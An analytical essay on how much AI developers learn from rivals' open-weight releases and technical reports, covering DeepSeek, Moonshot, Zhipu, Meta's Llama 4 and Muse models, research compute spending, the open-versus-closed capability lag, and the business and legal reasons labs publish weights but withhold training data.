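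The data probably made a considerable difference. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for the older V3.2, but its base model scored higher on 17 of 24 tests in DeepSeek's comparison. By the usual estimate, pretraining V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens took 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for the original pretraining of V3, on which V3.2 builds. DeepSeek credits the improvement to the design, data and training together. A rival can copy most of the design and the training settings without knowing how much of the improvement it will get.

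Moonshot published somewhat more about K2's data, including an experiment on rewriting. It had a language model rewrite factual texts in various styles, one section at a time, and checked each version against the original. It then trained an early version of K2 in three ways and tested it on short factual questions:

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original, read ten times | 23.8% |
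| One rewritten version, read ten times | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions, each read once | 28.9% |

Most of the gain came from the first rewriting, and Moonshot rewrote each of its other large text collections at most twice. Another lab can test this useful result cheaply. But the report doesn't include the rewriting instructions, name the model that did the rewriting or give the share of K2's data that was rewritten text. It lists four kinds of data (web text, code, mathematics and knowledge) but not their proportions. Moonshot says it ran data experiments for each kind but gives few results.

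AI companies commonly disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which added questions about how companies acquire data and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Training data was among the areas in which companies disclosed least, along with training compute and the use and impact of models after release. Developers of open models scored above the average.

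### Recipes that outsiders can run

A firm that wants one of Allen-Zhu's 48 linear models can train it from the published recipe. The largest have 8 billion parameters, and training one on a trillion tokens takes about 40,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $100,000. By contrast, anyone can download K2, but nobody outside Moonshot has the data to repeat its training run.

Allen-Zhu's models all learned from Nemotron-CC, a public Nvidia dataset that combines filtering with rewriting by language models. The published results allow a rough comparison of how much data, settings and design each matter for models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens:

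- Nvidia reported that models trained on Nemotron-CC scored 3 and 7 points higher on average than models trained on two other public datasets, which were heavily filtered but not rewritten.
- Allen-Zhu's standard Llama model scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's own baseline with the same data and budget. He credits this to choosing the learning rate more carefully.
- Adding his own invention, Canon layers, improved the average by 0.8 points.

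The averages don't all cover the same tests, and a different design change might have helped more. Even so, the choice of data mattered most in these experiments, and K2's and V4's reports describe data in the least detail. The 2.5 points also show that two teams can get noticeably different results from the same public data.

Canon layers let each token draw directly on the three tokens before it, without using attention. Allen-Zhu tested them in eight pairs of Transformers. The models in each pair were trained on the same data, in the same order and on the same schedule, and differed only in the Canon layers and an associated change to how the model encodes position. The Canon model had the higher average score in all eight pairs. With 8 billion parameters, it needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on the general-knowledge test MMLU. A rival can use these results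 to decide whether to adopt the layers, without downloading any of the models.

The experiments also suggest that a firm that tests ideas only on a small scale could easily reject a good design. When Allen-Zhu trained carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, most differences between designs disappeared, including the benefit of Canon layers. The differences became measurable at a trillion tokens or more.

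Two much larger open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and one from Marin with 535 billion, have added similar layers since Allen-Zhu published his code and results. But short connections between neighbouring tokens are an older idea, so the timing doesn't prove that either team got it from him.

OLMo 3, SmolLM3 and Marin come closest to complete recipes. The research institute Ai2 published OLMo 3 with the data, code and checkpoints from each stage of training. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, Hugging Face published the dataset mixture and the settings for each stage. Marin's researchers post their experiments publicly while they are running, including ones that fail, so outsiders can see some of the rejected choices that other developers keep private.

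Outsiders have already found a weakness in OLMo 3's recipe by running a version of it. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a new kind of language model built on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 configuration. During training, its developers saw the same persistent growth in attention scores that Moonshot had seen. To find the cause, they trained baselines with AdamW and Muon, keeping the other settings the same. The Muon baseline had the problem even without their new design.

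They traced it mainly to combining Muon with the way OLMo 3 normalizes queries and keys. OLMo 3 normalizes all the heads in a layer together, which controls only their total size, so one head can keep growing while the others shrink. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth in every comparison. This agrees with what DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot had found about applying Muon to each head separately.

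The NCP-ArchPreview team nevertheless kept OLMo 3's original normalization in its main experiments to compare its model fairly with OLMo 3. Teams that start from a fully open recipe can make such comparisons because they know what the original developer did. With K2 or V4, any difference between a rival's model and the original could also come from the undisclosed data.

But a small open recipe can't prepare a firm for every problem in a frontier run. OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 are dense models with at most 32 billion parameters, so even their complete training records contain nothing about the jumps in error that DeepSeek had to control in V4's expert layers. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts and much closer in size to leading labs' releases, so its records are more useful to a firm planning a run on that scale.

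## What firms built after the releases, and what they still lacked

By late January 2025, any firm could download DeepSeek-V3 and R1 and read the reports on both. Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) each released a large model that July. Meta had far more money than either, but the Llama 4 models it released in April were widely considered disappointing. It took Meta another year to produce a model that could compete with the best.

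### Similar computing, similar models

Figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, show roughly whether firms with similar computing power built similarly strong models. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch also estimates the computing power used to train some models.

| Model | Released | Training computing (10²⁴ operations) | Index score |
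|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| Zhipu's GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 4.4 | 141.4 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Zhipu's GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 | 144.6 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

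By this measure, the four Chinese firms ended up close together. Their models' scores are within 7 points of each other, and Epoch's margins of error overlap for most of them. (It puts K2 Thinking between 142.4 and 152.1, for example, and GLM-4.7 between 141.6 and 150.5.) Later models also tend to score higher, so part of the spread comes from different release dates.

That fits the idea that public releases supplied much of what the firms needed, but there are other explanations. All four could read the same papers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot may also have learned from Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleged in February 2026.

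K2 is probably the best candidate for a successor to V3. Moonshot trained it from scratch, using a design adapted from V3, and the reasoning version scored 3.4 points above the updated R1 with about the same amount of computing. But Moonshot also added its own optimizer and ran its own experiments on how many experts and attention heads to use. It hasn't published a comparison showing how much the parts from DeepSeek contributed.

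Zhipu took longer to catch up. GLM-4.6 scored slightly below the updated R1. GLM-5 adopted DeepSeek's attention design in February 2026 and scored 146.6, almost the same as V3.2. Two months later GLM-5.1 reached 149.9, mainly through more post-training.

### Llama 4

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*, summarised a report by The Information that Meta had set up four groups to study DeepSeek. Two were meant to find out how DeepSeek trained and ran its models so cheaply, a third looked into its training data, and the fourth considered how to restructure Llama in response. A Meta infrastructure director had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform the next Llama. Meta's spokesperson said only that the company regularly evaluates all competing models.

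DeepSeek's release could help the groups studying cost and design much more than the one studying data.

R1's success apparently made Meta reconsider the design of Llama 4, according to a CNBC report that Siegler quotes in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*. Earlier Llama models were dense, and some staff wanted Llama 4 to be dense too. Meta had originally planned to build better voice recognition on a dense model. Executives chose a mixture of experts instead, partly because of DeepSeek's innovations and partly because they hoped to pull ahead of OpenAI.

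Meta released the first Llama 4 models about ten weeks after the news of the war rooms, which is very little time to design, test, pretrain and post-train a model. Meta probably already had mixture-of-experts work under way, in which case the decision in January may have been about which project to finish.

Independent testers found the models mediocre at best. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had fudged the benchmark results a little, according to Understanding AI. Meta had fine-tuned special versions for particular tests.

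The most detailed account of what went wrong is about Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which Meta announced but postponed. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) blame the training data, the way Meta ran its experiments, and two design choices. They are outside analysts and Meta hasn't confirmed their account, but it is specific enough to compare with what DeepSeek had published.

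One of the design choices was chunked attention, which reduces computation by splitting a text into blocks and having each token attend only to earlier tokens in its own block. With blocks of 8,000 tokens, a text of 24,000 tokens needs only a third of the usual comparisons. But token 8,001 starts a new block, so in the layers that use chunked attention, it can't attend to anything that came before. A model that reasons at length will often cross such a boundary in the middle of an argument. Behemoth had some layers that could attend to the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think these weren't enough. They also believe Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have revealed the problem.

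The other was expert-choice routing. In V3, each token goes to the experts that the router scores highest for that token. Expert-choice routing reverses this, so that each expert takes the tokens with the highest scores for that expert. If T tokens go through E experts and each token should use K experts on average, each expert takes

N = K × T / E

tokens. With 128,000 tokens, 128 experts and K = 2, every expert takes exactly 2,000 tokens, so no processor sits idle while another is overloaded. The disadvantage is that many experts may pick the same token while others get little attention. It also works badly once the model is in use, because the model then writes one token at a time and each expert has hardly any tokens to choose from. Meta switched to ordinary routing partway through the run, and Patel and colleagues say the result was clearly worse than if it had used ordinary routing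 throughout.

V3's files show that a large model can work well with ordinary routing, so they could have helped Meta with this choice. But a firm partway through a training run can't get the full benefit of such a lesson until its next model.

DeepSeek's release could have helped Meta much less with the other two problems. Meta had relied on public web data and switched during the run to text from its own web crawler. The new text was better in principle, but the team struggled to clean and deduplicate it because nobody had tested the process at that scale. Meta also adopted some design choices without proper ablations, and the team had no leader to decide between competing research directions. The smaller Llama 4 models were trained on Behemoth's logits, which let them avoid some of its design flaws but limited how good they could become.

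### Meta's recovery and two newcomers

Meta responded by buying talent. It paid $14.3 billion in 2025 for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, according to Fortune (2026), and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI organisation. Patel and colleagues put the typical offer to researchers at $200 million over four years, and say that Meta hired people from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* describes how Wang assembled a core group of about 100 researchers in a restricted part of Meta's headquarters. In March 2026, Meta moved engineers into a new unit, where some of them collected data.

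The organisation's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, and Meta kept its weights private. Epoch AI scores it at 155.1, about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released twelve days later, scores 3.5 points lower. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark did best on health questions and tasks that involve images, and fell short in coding and multi-step work.

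In October, Meta released two more models within days of each other. Muse Wonder is a closed model, which Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Lambert thinks it is probably a version of the earlier Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. He ranks it above Zhipu's GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

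Muse Spark Open uses neither compressed attention nor shared experts, two prominent parts of DeepSeek's design. Meta therefore recovered without adopting much of what one of its war rooms had studied. The researchers it hired knew how other frontier labs worked, and that knowledge was probably more useful than anything Meta could download.

Two other American firms released or announced large open-weight models late in 2026. Reflection announced its first model, Beam, in the same week as Muse Spark Open. Lambert says that without those two models, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives Ergo a score of 323, the highest of any American open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the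 same index.

A firm's first model is useful for judging the effect of public releases, because the firm has few earlier experiments of its own to draw on. Beam suggests that a newcomer can now build a fairly strong model. But newcomers also hire experienced researchers, and Reflection and Amazon had almost two years of other firms' papers as well as the weights.

### Computing, staff, data and timing

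A lack of computing power doesn't explain Llama 4's shortcomings. In 2024, Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, on about 15 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly eleven times as many as V3's pretraining. The same week that news of the war rooms came out, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025.

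More computing doesn't guarantee a better model at other firms either. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 86 times as many as Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later and scored slightly higher. Chinese firms may have become more efficient because they had fewer chips. The Hindustan Times cites their early and extensive use of mixtures of experts as an example.

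Staff is a better explanation for Meta's trouble. Competitors had hired away key Llama researchers, and by July 2025 Meta still had no reasoning model, according to Fortune (2025). The company also had less experience with reinforcement learning than its rivals, as Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race* reports. (The same article says that DeepSeek built its models on Llama. That is true only of some of the small models it trained on R1's answers.)

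Data mattered too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of staff. Meta could collect as much web text as almost anyone, but according to Patel and colleagues, it lacked a tested process for cleaning that text and people who knew how to judge the result.

Llama 4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta had about ten weeks to use what it learned from R1, while Moonshot had more than six months between V3's release and K2's. It is fairer to compare what each firm had by the end of 2025. By then Moonshot had released K2 Thinking and Zhipu had released GLM-4.7, while Meta had released no new flagship since April. So Meta was still behind after having as long as the others to study the files.

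The best explanation is probably that Meta lacked an experienced team that could decide what to test and recognise a failing experiment. It gained such a team between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, whereas it had plenty of computing power throughout. But Meta also improved its data and had another year to read public research, so nobody can say how much the new staff contributed.

### Reasoning models after o1

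OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. The company kept the weights and training method private, but said that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and that its scores rose with more training and more time to think.

DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable open reasoning model. Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, the same month. Neither firm could have copied the other's release, so each must have found a working method independently.

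Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible. It estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 perhaps ten times as many, though the o1 figure is speculative. It also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information.

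Knowing that something works is valuable because research budgets depend on the chance of success. Suppose a project costs $10 million and success would be worth $40 million. If a firm thinks the chance of success is 15%, the project would lose $4 million on average, so the firm would reject it. If a rival then shows that the goal is achievable, but not how to achieve it, the firm might raise its estimate to 50%, since it still has to find the method. The project would now make $10 million on average.

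DeepSeek probably needed less persuading than most. In a July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, two months before o1, its founder Liang Wenfeng named mathematics and code as one of the company's three main bets. He compared them to Go, because a model can check its own results and might reach a high level by teaching itself. DeepSeek had also published GRPO by then. OpenAI's success may have given the work higher priority, but DeepSeek already had the idea and much of the method.

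Firms that knew reasoning models were possible also still had most of the research to do. DeepSeek tried two approaches that failed, and unlike o1's release, its R1 paper could save other firms from repeating them.

Meta had much more information to work from than DeepSeek did. It had the example of o1 from September 2024, and from January 2025 it also had R1's weights and a description of its training method. But it didn't release a large reasoning model until Muse Spark, almost fifteen months after R1. A lack of information about how to train such a model can't have been its main constraint for most of that time.

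### The research behind a final run

News outlets often reported that V3 cost about $6 million to train, as Windows Central did in its article on the war rooms. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report, which multiplies 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek says in the same passage that this covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and ablations on design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries.

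That final run used little computing compared with what DeepSeek may have had. The analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview, guessed that the company had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation processors. If he was right, together they could have done 2.788 million GPU-hours of work in about 56 hours. DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged only 10,000 older chips, so this estimate is very uncertain.

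DeepSeek hasn't published its research spending, but two Chinese competitors did when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' filings to estimate what share of that spending went to the final training runs of released models.

| Company | Period | Research and development computing | Share for final runs |
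|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals for Zhipu and MiniMax come from the filings, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each final run. They divided the number of operations in the run by the number a processor performs in an hour, then multiplied by the hourly rental price. K2's pretraining, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ per second, and if it reaches a quarter of that in practice, the run takes about 3.4 million GPU-hours. At $2 per hour, that would cost $6.7 million. Processors might reach 15% to 35% of their maximum and rent for $1.50 to $3 per hour, so the real cost could be roughly $4 million to $17 million. The shares in the table are uncertain for the same reason.

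If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research computing, as they did at these three companies, the run's $5.576 million cost would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the real share, so this range only illustrates how much work could lie behind a published model.

The rest of the money pays for generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases, as well as for experiments that a rival could skip. Denain and Wu also point out that they measured spending, and that experiments leave processors idle more often than final runs do. Experiments therefore probably make up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

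These figures can help test whether followers save on research, because a firm that learns what works from others should need fewer experiments for each final run. For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI put about $9.40 into other research computing, Zhipu $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. MiniMax's figure looks like a large saving, and Zhipu's like a modest one.

But the evidence is thin, as Denain and Wu acknowledge. Much of MiniMax's final-run computing went to video models, and without those its final-run share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Zhipu's 12.3%. That understates MiniMax's true share, because Denain and Wu couldn't remove video research from the total. Zhipu's true share may be lower than 12.3%, because the filings leave out any research it did on its own hardware.

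V3's weights were available for the second half of the period covered for Zhipu, yet Zhipu still spent most of its research money on work other than final training runs. A release may help such a firm run better experiments without reducing how many it runs. A firm that wants to surpass the model it studied has good reason to spend any savings on new questions.

Even a leading, well-funded lab can misread its own experiments. Patel and colleagues describe how OpenAI used its private code to check GPT-4.5's progress, because the model shouldn't have seen that code in training. The results looked very promising until the team realised during the run that the model had memorised parts of the code that employees had copied from public sources.

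### Liang's claim that technology has no secrets

In the 2024 interview, Liang was asked whether others would quickly copy DeepSeek's compressed attention. He replied that the company's advantage was its team, whose members gained know-how with each project and formed an organisation that could keep inventing. Later he added, "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost." He gave the example of Nvidia, whose processors he said are in theory easy to replicate, though a competitor would still have to build a team from scratch and catch up with the next generation.

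Compressed attention took time to spread. DeepSeek described it in May 2024, and it reached Moonshot's flagship line 14 months later with K2, Mistral's after 19 months with Mistral Large 3, and Zhipu's after 21 months with GLM-5. Difficulty doesn't explain all of that delay, since a firm can usually change its attention design only when it starts a new model. Still, rivals took much longer to adopt a design that DeepSeek had published in full than DeepSeek took to match o1, whose method OpenAI kept secret. A firm's motivation to get a result may matter as much as the information available to it.

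Meta's experience supports Liang on cost. Patel and colleagues say that Zuckerberg identified talent and computing as Meta's two main shortcomings, and Meta spent billions on both. Meta's experience also complicates Liang's view that a team is a lasting advantage, because Meta bought much of its know-how by hiring people from competitors, and DeepSeek could lose people the same way.

Liang also said that Chinese firms lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people, not capital. At DeepSeek, anyone with an idea could use the training cluster without asking permission, and the company assigned more resources once an idea looked promising. Patel and colleagues describe Meta as almost the opposite, with competing directions and nobody to choose between them. The contrast makes Liang's explanation plausible, but both descriptions are anecdotes from people who already knew which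 company had done better.

His claim is also hard to disprove as stated, because either outcome fits it. If a rival catches up in four months, the technology had no secrets, and if it takes two years, replication took time and cost. The claim would be more useful with a prediction about which firms will catch up fastest. If know-how matters most, a small, experienced team should beat a richer firm with a weaker team, even when both have the same files. Moonshot and Meta fit that prediction in 2025. In 2026 Meta had both money and a stronger team, and it overtook Moonshot on Epoch's index.

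### How far open models lag, and what that measures

Raschka measured how far open-weight models were behind closed ones on the day their weights came out. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that had reached the same score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The lag is the number of days between the two releases. Raschka names the closed model for the last two rows below, and the others can be identified by their release dates.

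| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind | Closed model that first reached its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 | Claude Fable 5 |

Flagship open models were roughly two to six months behind at release. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December.

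Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports similar results from its own index, with an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Open models lagged further on some specialised tests, by six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

The measured lag can vary a lot with the choice of test. Raschka's measure puts Llama 3.1 405B level with GPT-4o, 71 days behind. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, it only matched the original GPT-4, which was more than a year old.

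An open model can also be much less capable than the best closed model even when the lag is short. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) points out that the lag measures the delay at only one level of ability. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an earlier Artificial Analysis index and was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Raschka notes that closed labs may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

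None of these lags measures what rivals learned from open weights. For instance, R1's lag is the 130 days DeepSeek took to match o1-preview, which had no public weights. That figure doesn't depend on whether anyone else downloaded R1.

Closed labs can also download open models, so if a DeepSeek release made everyone's training 20% more efficient, the lag might not change. *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes this point about efficiency in general: a firm with a tenth of its competitor's computing power still has a tenth after both adopt the same improvement. For the lag to shrink, open developers would have to benefit more than closed ones. A constant lag is therefore possible whether developers learn a great deal from releases or almost nothing.

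The lag also depends on many things other than learning. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and thinks this gap matters more than any efficiency smaller labs gain by copying. Distillation from closed models could shorten the lag without help from open weights, and a closed lab could lengthen it by releasing a finished model a month earlier.

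A more useful comparison would measure how long rivals take to match an open model, and an equally strong closed model, with models they train from scratch. If weights help with building successors, rivals should match the open model sooner or with less compute. The comparison would have to allow for training time. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new run might take, even for a firm that already knows exactly what to copy.

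By that standard, some of the fastest cases are weak evidence of learning from releases. Kimi K2.5 passed DeepSeek-V3.2's score 57 days after V3.2 came out, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking passed the updated R1 after 58 days. Both firms must have started most of the work before they saw the model they passed. Comparisons that begin at least three months after a release would avoid this problem, but by then firms have also read several newer papers and downloaded several newer models.

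Experiments inside a firm could separate these influences much better. A developer could test a borrowed part with paired training runs, first at a moderate size and then at a larger one. It could also record which experiments it cancelled because a rival had published the answer, and estimate what they would have cost. Moonshot may well have done paired runs before it chose V3's attention for K2. If so, it already has some of the evidence that outsiders lack.

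## Why developers publish weights but withhold recipes

Moonshot publishes K3's weights but keeps most of its experiments private, although the experiments would probably help its rivals more. Many developers make the same choice, others keep both private, and governments argue over whether to restrict releases. Each position depends on an assumption about what a release reveals.

### Meta and the short life of a lead

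Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known case for open weights in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published alongside Llama 3.1. He said free weights wouldn't undercut Meta's revenue because the company doesn't make its money by selling access to models. He also wanted Meta never to depend on a competitor's closed models the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. If outsiders adopted Llama, they would build tools and cheaper ways of running it, which Meta could use too. He thought competition was so close that releasing one model wouldn't give away a large lead.

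The evidence supports the last point fairly well for successors. DeepSeek released V3 five months after Llama 3.1, with a different design and far less computing, so it probably relied little on Llama 3.1's weights. Meta also got some of the outside help that Zuckerberg expected. Nvidia used Llama to develop Puzzle, a method for making models cheaper to run, and published the method, so Meta can try it on its own models.

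But Meta no longer applies the argument to its best models. In spring 2026 it withheld Muse Spark's weights, citing safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. In August Zuckerberg published a second essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Reuters reports that he argued for spreading AI beyond a few hands and for lowering US barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes the model Meta released that day, Muse Glimmer, as small enough to run on a laptop. In October Meta released the much larger Muse Spark Open but kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed.

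Timing may explain part of this. RedMonk finds that American developers often publish weights a hundred days or more after announcing a model, if they publish them at all, while Chinese developers typically take 10 to 14 days. It thinks the delays are now more likely to be for commercial reasons than for safety reviews. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by three or four months on average. A developer that waits that long can sell its model while the model is ahead, then publish the weights when rivals have nearly caught up. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument applies much better to a delayed release than to a new flagship.

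### Liang's sixfold price

Liang Wenfeng went further in a four-hour meeting with DeepSeek's new investors on 20 May 2026, according to minutes that leaked in July. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the minutes (Beliūnas, 2026, *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*). Fortune (2026) separately supports one part of them, citing a Bloomberg report that Liang promised investors in at least one meeting to keep developing open-source models.

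According to the English version of the transcript in Wu (2026), *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, Liang said that DeepSeek might open even its strongest model, and that he saw no benefit in closed ones. His main reason was that, although anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, he thought few companies could serve the model as cheaply as DeepSeek does. DeepSeek sets its prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months. If the hardware lasts five years, it earns about six times its cost.

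In the minutes, Liang accepts that open weights are compatible with a sixfold return but not a hundredfold one. Suppose a request costs DeepSeek 1 cent to serve. If DeepSeek charges 6 cents, another host that needs 7 cents to serve the same request can't compete. If DeepSeek charges 100 cents, even a host with costs of 20 cents can undercut it.

The sixfold figure fits what DeepSeek has published. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites the company's 2025 analysis of one day of R1 service, which gives income of $562,027 and a profit of 545% of costs. That implies costs of about $87,000, so income was 6.45 times costs. Beliūnas describes the margin as theoretical, so DeepSeek's actual income may have been lower.

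Liang's assumption may hold only for a developer with unusually low costs. Most of the providers selling Moonshot's K3 when its weights came out matched Moonshot's own price. Some may have accepted a loss to attract customers, but high running costs evidently didn't keep them out. Moonshot's licence restricts large sellers, and Alibaba also put a commercially restrictive licence on its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8-Max, RedMonk reports. Both companies seem to consider outside hosts a threat to their income.

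Liang was just as relaxed about rivals' next models. He told investors that DeepSeek was willing to help competitors, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. According to the minutes, he offered to explain its methods to anyone who couldn't reproduce them. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by helping because it published its work anyway.

But Liang also said that data make up almost half of a model. In the Q&A that The Low Down translated, he said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and that the main limit on getting more high-quality data was time, not money. DeepSeek shares its designs and algorithms generously but doesn't publish this data, which, by Liang's own account, a rival would need a long time to rebuild.

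Liang named computing power, not know-how, as the main gap with the United States, according to Reuters. If he is right, a published design gives little help to a Chinese rival that is also short of chips. But an American lab with far more chips can use the same design and could gain more from it in absolute terms. Liang's claim that DeepSeek has lost nothing through openness cannot be checked because, as Wu notes, nobody can see what would have happened if it had kept its models closed.

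### What wide use brings without the recipe

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, objected to giving models away, telling analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later Amazon announced the open-weight model Ergo. The release may still make business sense for Amazon, because it rents out the computers that people need to run such a model.

RedMonk describes similar motives at other companies. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run models, and IBM sells consulting and software to customers of its Granite models. Alibaba and Google can use their models to attract business to their clouds. Open weights can also help a company overtake an established competitor. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that the original developer benefits from "an ecosystem it did not have to build entirely by itself".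 According to a report that RedMonk cites, Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5% of enterprise use on the marketplace OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% by summer 2026.

Publishing can also help a company hire. Before the leak, Liang said that open work attracts talent and that technologists find it rewarding when others follow them, according to Fortune (2025). Papers are probably more useful for hiring than weights, because they show who had which idea. This gives a company a reason to publish a new attention mechanism or optimizer, but less reason to publish a list of data sources, which would bring its researchers much less recognition.

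Nearly all these gains come from people running the model, adapting it or reading about it. Customers don't need to train the model from scratch, so a developer loses little of the benefit by withholding its data and failed experiments. It could gain from publishing the full recipe if outsiders found faults in it, as they did with OLMo 3's, but those outsiders were working with a 7-billion-parameter design. Very few could afford to test changes to a trillion-parameter recipe, and most of those would be competitors.

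### Legal reasons to withhold data

A developer can hardly be confident that it is safe to publish a list of its data sources. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA listed Books3, a collection that contained pirated books, and authors who sued Meta in July 2023 cited that disclosure. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. A judge ruled for Meta on the main copyright claim in 2025, but that year Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

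Publishing the data itself creates further legal risks. Even if a court allows a company to train on copyrighted text, the company may have no right to distribute copies. Contracts or privacy rules also cover some data, such as licensed archives and customers' conversations. And if a developer has trained on a closed model's answers in breach of its terms, the dataset could prove it. In his August essay, Zuckerberg asked for fewer barriers around data use, according to eWeek, so the law constrains Meta's training as well as what it can publish.

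Publishing weights exposes a developer much less than publishing a list of training sources, because outsiders can't reconstruct that list from the weights. A developer can therefore release a model while keeping the evidence of what it was trained on private.

Trade-secret law also gives developers a reason to withhold recipes, since it protects information only while it stays secret. A developer that publishes weights has to rely on its licence to protect them, and RedMonk notes that courts haven't settled whether copyright applies to weights.

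Developers also withhold results that contain no one else's text, such as an ablation on expert counts or a learning rate that made training fail. Companies probably keep these private for competitive reasons, or because nobody had time to write them up, rather than because of legal risk.

### Developers that keep their weights

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that open weights don't bring the usual benefits of open-source software. Programmers can read source code, find its faults and combine their improvements. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so he didn't expect progress to accumulate as it does in software.

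Researchers have learned little from released weights about how developers trained their models. But DeepSeek and Moonshot have each built on the other's work, and their improvements have added up, mainly because both companies also published papers and code.

The argument also gives Anthropic no reason to keep its own models closed, because a developer risks less by publishing weights if rivals can learn little from them. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei bases his caution on the dangers of people using the finished model. He writes that a developer can't withdraw weights after release, and that it is very hard to monitor their use or apply safeguards.

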